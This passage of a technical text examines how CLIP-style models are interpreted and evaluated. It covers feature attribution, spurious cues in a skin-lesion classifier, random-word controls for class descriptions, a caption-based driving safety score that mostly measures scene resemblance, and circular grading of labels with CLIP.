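where dⱼ is the decoder direction, x the image embedding and t the text embedding. The first term in the brackets is the score that the nearest-word rule uses. The second accounts for the fact that more of something the image already contains makes x longer without turning it towards the text. Suppose a decoder direction has a cosine of 0.20 with its label and 0.80 with the image, and y is 0.30. The brackets then contain 0.20 − 0.24, so the feature slightly lowers the image's similarity to its own label. Decoder directions close to the mean image are especially likely to have this problem, because they have high cosines with most images.

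Dreyer and colleagues checked the approximation by setting features to zero in order of estimated contribution, using images from 100 ImageNet classes. The output dropped faster with their measure than with five alternatives, including the plain cosine between direction and text.

They also looked for features that contributed far more than usual when an image scored highly for a class it did not belong to. They found more than 220 cases, including "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and pictures with writing in them. Such features can show that CLIP's score for a word depends on something other than the intended meaning.

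In a classifier for skin lesions built on a CLIP-style model, two of the most influential features seemed to respond to red or pink backgrounds. When the researchers tested this by adding red to the pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier therefore relied on redness, which the features' top images alone could not have shown.

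The features' names, however, came from another CLIP-style model, which compared words with the average of each feature's top images. Attribution can show that a feature matters, but its name needs a separate test. In the largest analysis, 17,455 features shared 5,363 labels, or about three features per label if every feature had a label. This repetition could come from several features representing the same concept, from overused words, or from both.

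### Random words and changed captions

Another way to test whether a word's meaning matters is to replace it with a meaningless one. A popular method for improving zero-shot classification adds descriptions from a language model to each class name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and averages the scores. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced these descriptions with random words and characters, and called the result WaffleCLIP. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets for one of the smaller CLIP models.

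| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| Descriptions from a language model | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| Descriptions belonging to other classes | 55.03% |

The gain from real descriptions is therefore not evidence that CLIP used their meaning. But the descriptions did affect its predictions, since those from the wrong class lowered accuracy. Real descriptions also changed more predictions than random strings did, and combining the two worked better than random strings alone. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) also suggests that the gains may come from varying the text around the class name. It reports no gain from random strings in its own setup, which looks for descriptions without the class name.

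A similar control for naming would add a few thousand random strings to the vocabulary. If these strings often outscore a unit's label, the label's score is little evidence that the label reflects the unit's content.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, changed the captions used to compute a safety score with a fixed CLIP model. The score is a camera frame's average cosine similarity to four captions about safe driving minus its average cosine similarity to four captions about danger. In a racing simulator, the score fell about twenty steps before the car hit something, as one would expect if it detected hazards. The programs driving the car never received the score, so they could not have reacted to it.

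Tetteh and Fleming conclude from their controls that the score instead mainly measures how closely a frame resembles the scene in the captions, a racing car on a track. A car about to crash has often already left that scene. Negating the safe captions hardly changed how far their similarity fell before contact (0.51 standard deviations, compared with 0.53). With captions about unrelated scenes, the similarity rose by 0.44. The full score fell by 1.37 standard deviations when hazards were far away and by only 0.34 when they were near, though the researchers did not test that difference. A score based only on the direction that all eight captions share kept 73% of the effect.

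The researchers prove that subtracting the danger captions from the safe ones cancels any vector that all eight share, but the remaining difference did not isolate danger. Likewise, removing an offset that all words share does not guarantee that the differences between words reflect the represented content. The caption tests cover one CLIP model and one camera view in one simulator, so other safety scores may behave differently.

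Practical success was not good evidence that the score reflected content either. In another driving simulator, the catastrophe rate was 19.2% after training with the score and 28.1% after training without it. When a constant replaced the changing confidence value, the rate was 17.6%, which was not detectably different from the rate with the real score.

### Grading CLIP's labels with CLIP

Some evaluations grade a label by its average CLIP similarity to the unit's top images. If the labeling method also used CLIP, the test is circular. The grade equals the word's dot product with the average embedding of those images, so a method that picks the word closest to that average always gets the best grade in the vocabulary, whether or not the word is right. In the earlier made-up example, "Tuesday" would again beat the correct label "dog". Testing on new images of the same kind would not help,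 because a word with a high mean score would score highly on those too.

Colin and colleagues' design was less circular because people wrote the descriptions, which covered SAE features from six vision models. The researchers scored each description by its average cosine similarity in one CLIP model to small crops from the feature's nine top images. The vision models' median scores ranged from 0.253 to 0.274, while descriptions paired with images from other features averaged 0.19. That baseline suits a single description written without looking at CLIP's scores, but it would be too low for the highest-scoring of 20,000 words.

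To test whether the results depended on the scoring model, they rescored all 4,470 descriptions with six other image–text encoders. Their table gives rank correlations with the original scores of 0.70 to 0.91, but their text gives 0.74 to 0.94. Among the five models of equal size, every encoder ranked the same model highest and the same one lowest. SigLIP ranked its own features last, which counts against a simple bias toward an encoder's own features. The middle of the ranking was less stable. The original scorer placed CLIP's features above those of DINOv2 and DINOv3, while the BLIP encoder placed them below both.

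The check therefore supports the broad comparison between vision models, but it cannot show that individual descriptions are right. All the encoders learned from images paired with text, so they may share a bias toward common objects or generic phrases. Suppose each encoder's scores consist of a shared bias with a variance of 4 and independent noise with a variance of 1. The scores of any two encoders would then have a correlation of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, even if neither encoder's scores measured accuracy.

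A separate task in the same study avoids this problem. Participants clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image, and the researchers compared the clicks with a map of the feature's activation, without using any text. Across the six models, the results correlated with the description scores at 0.84. This suggests that the description scores reflect how well people understand a model's features, although six models are a small sample and the correlation is weak evidence about any one label.
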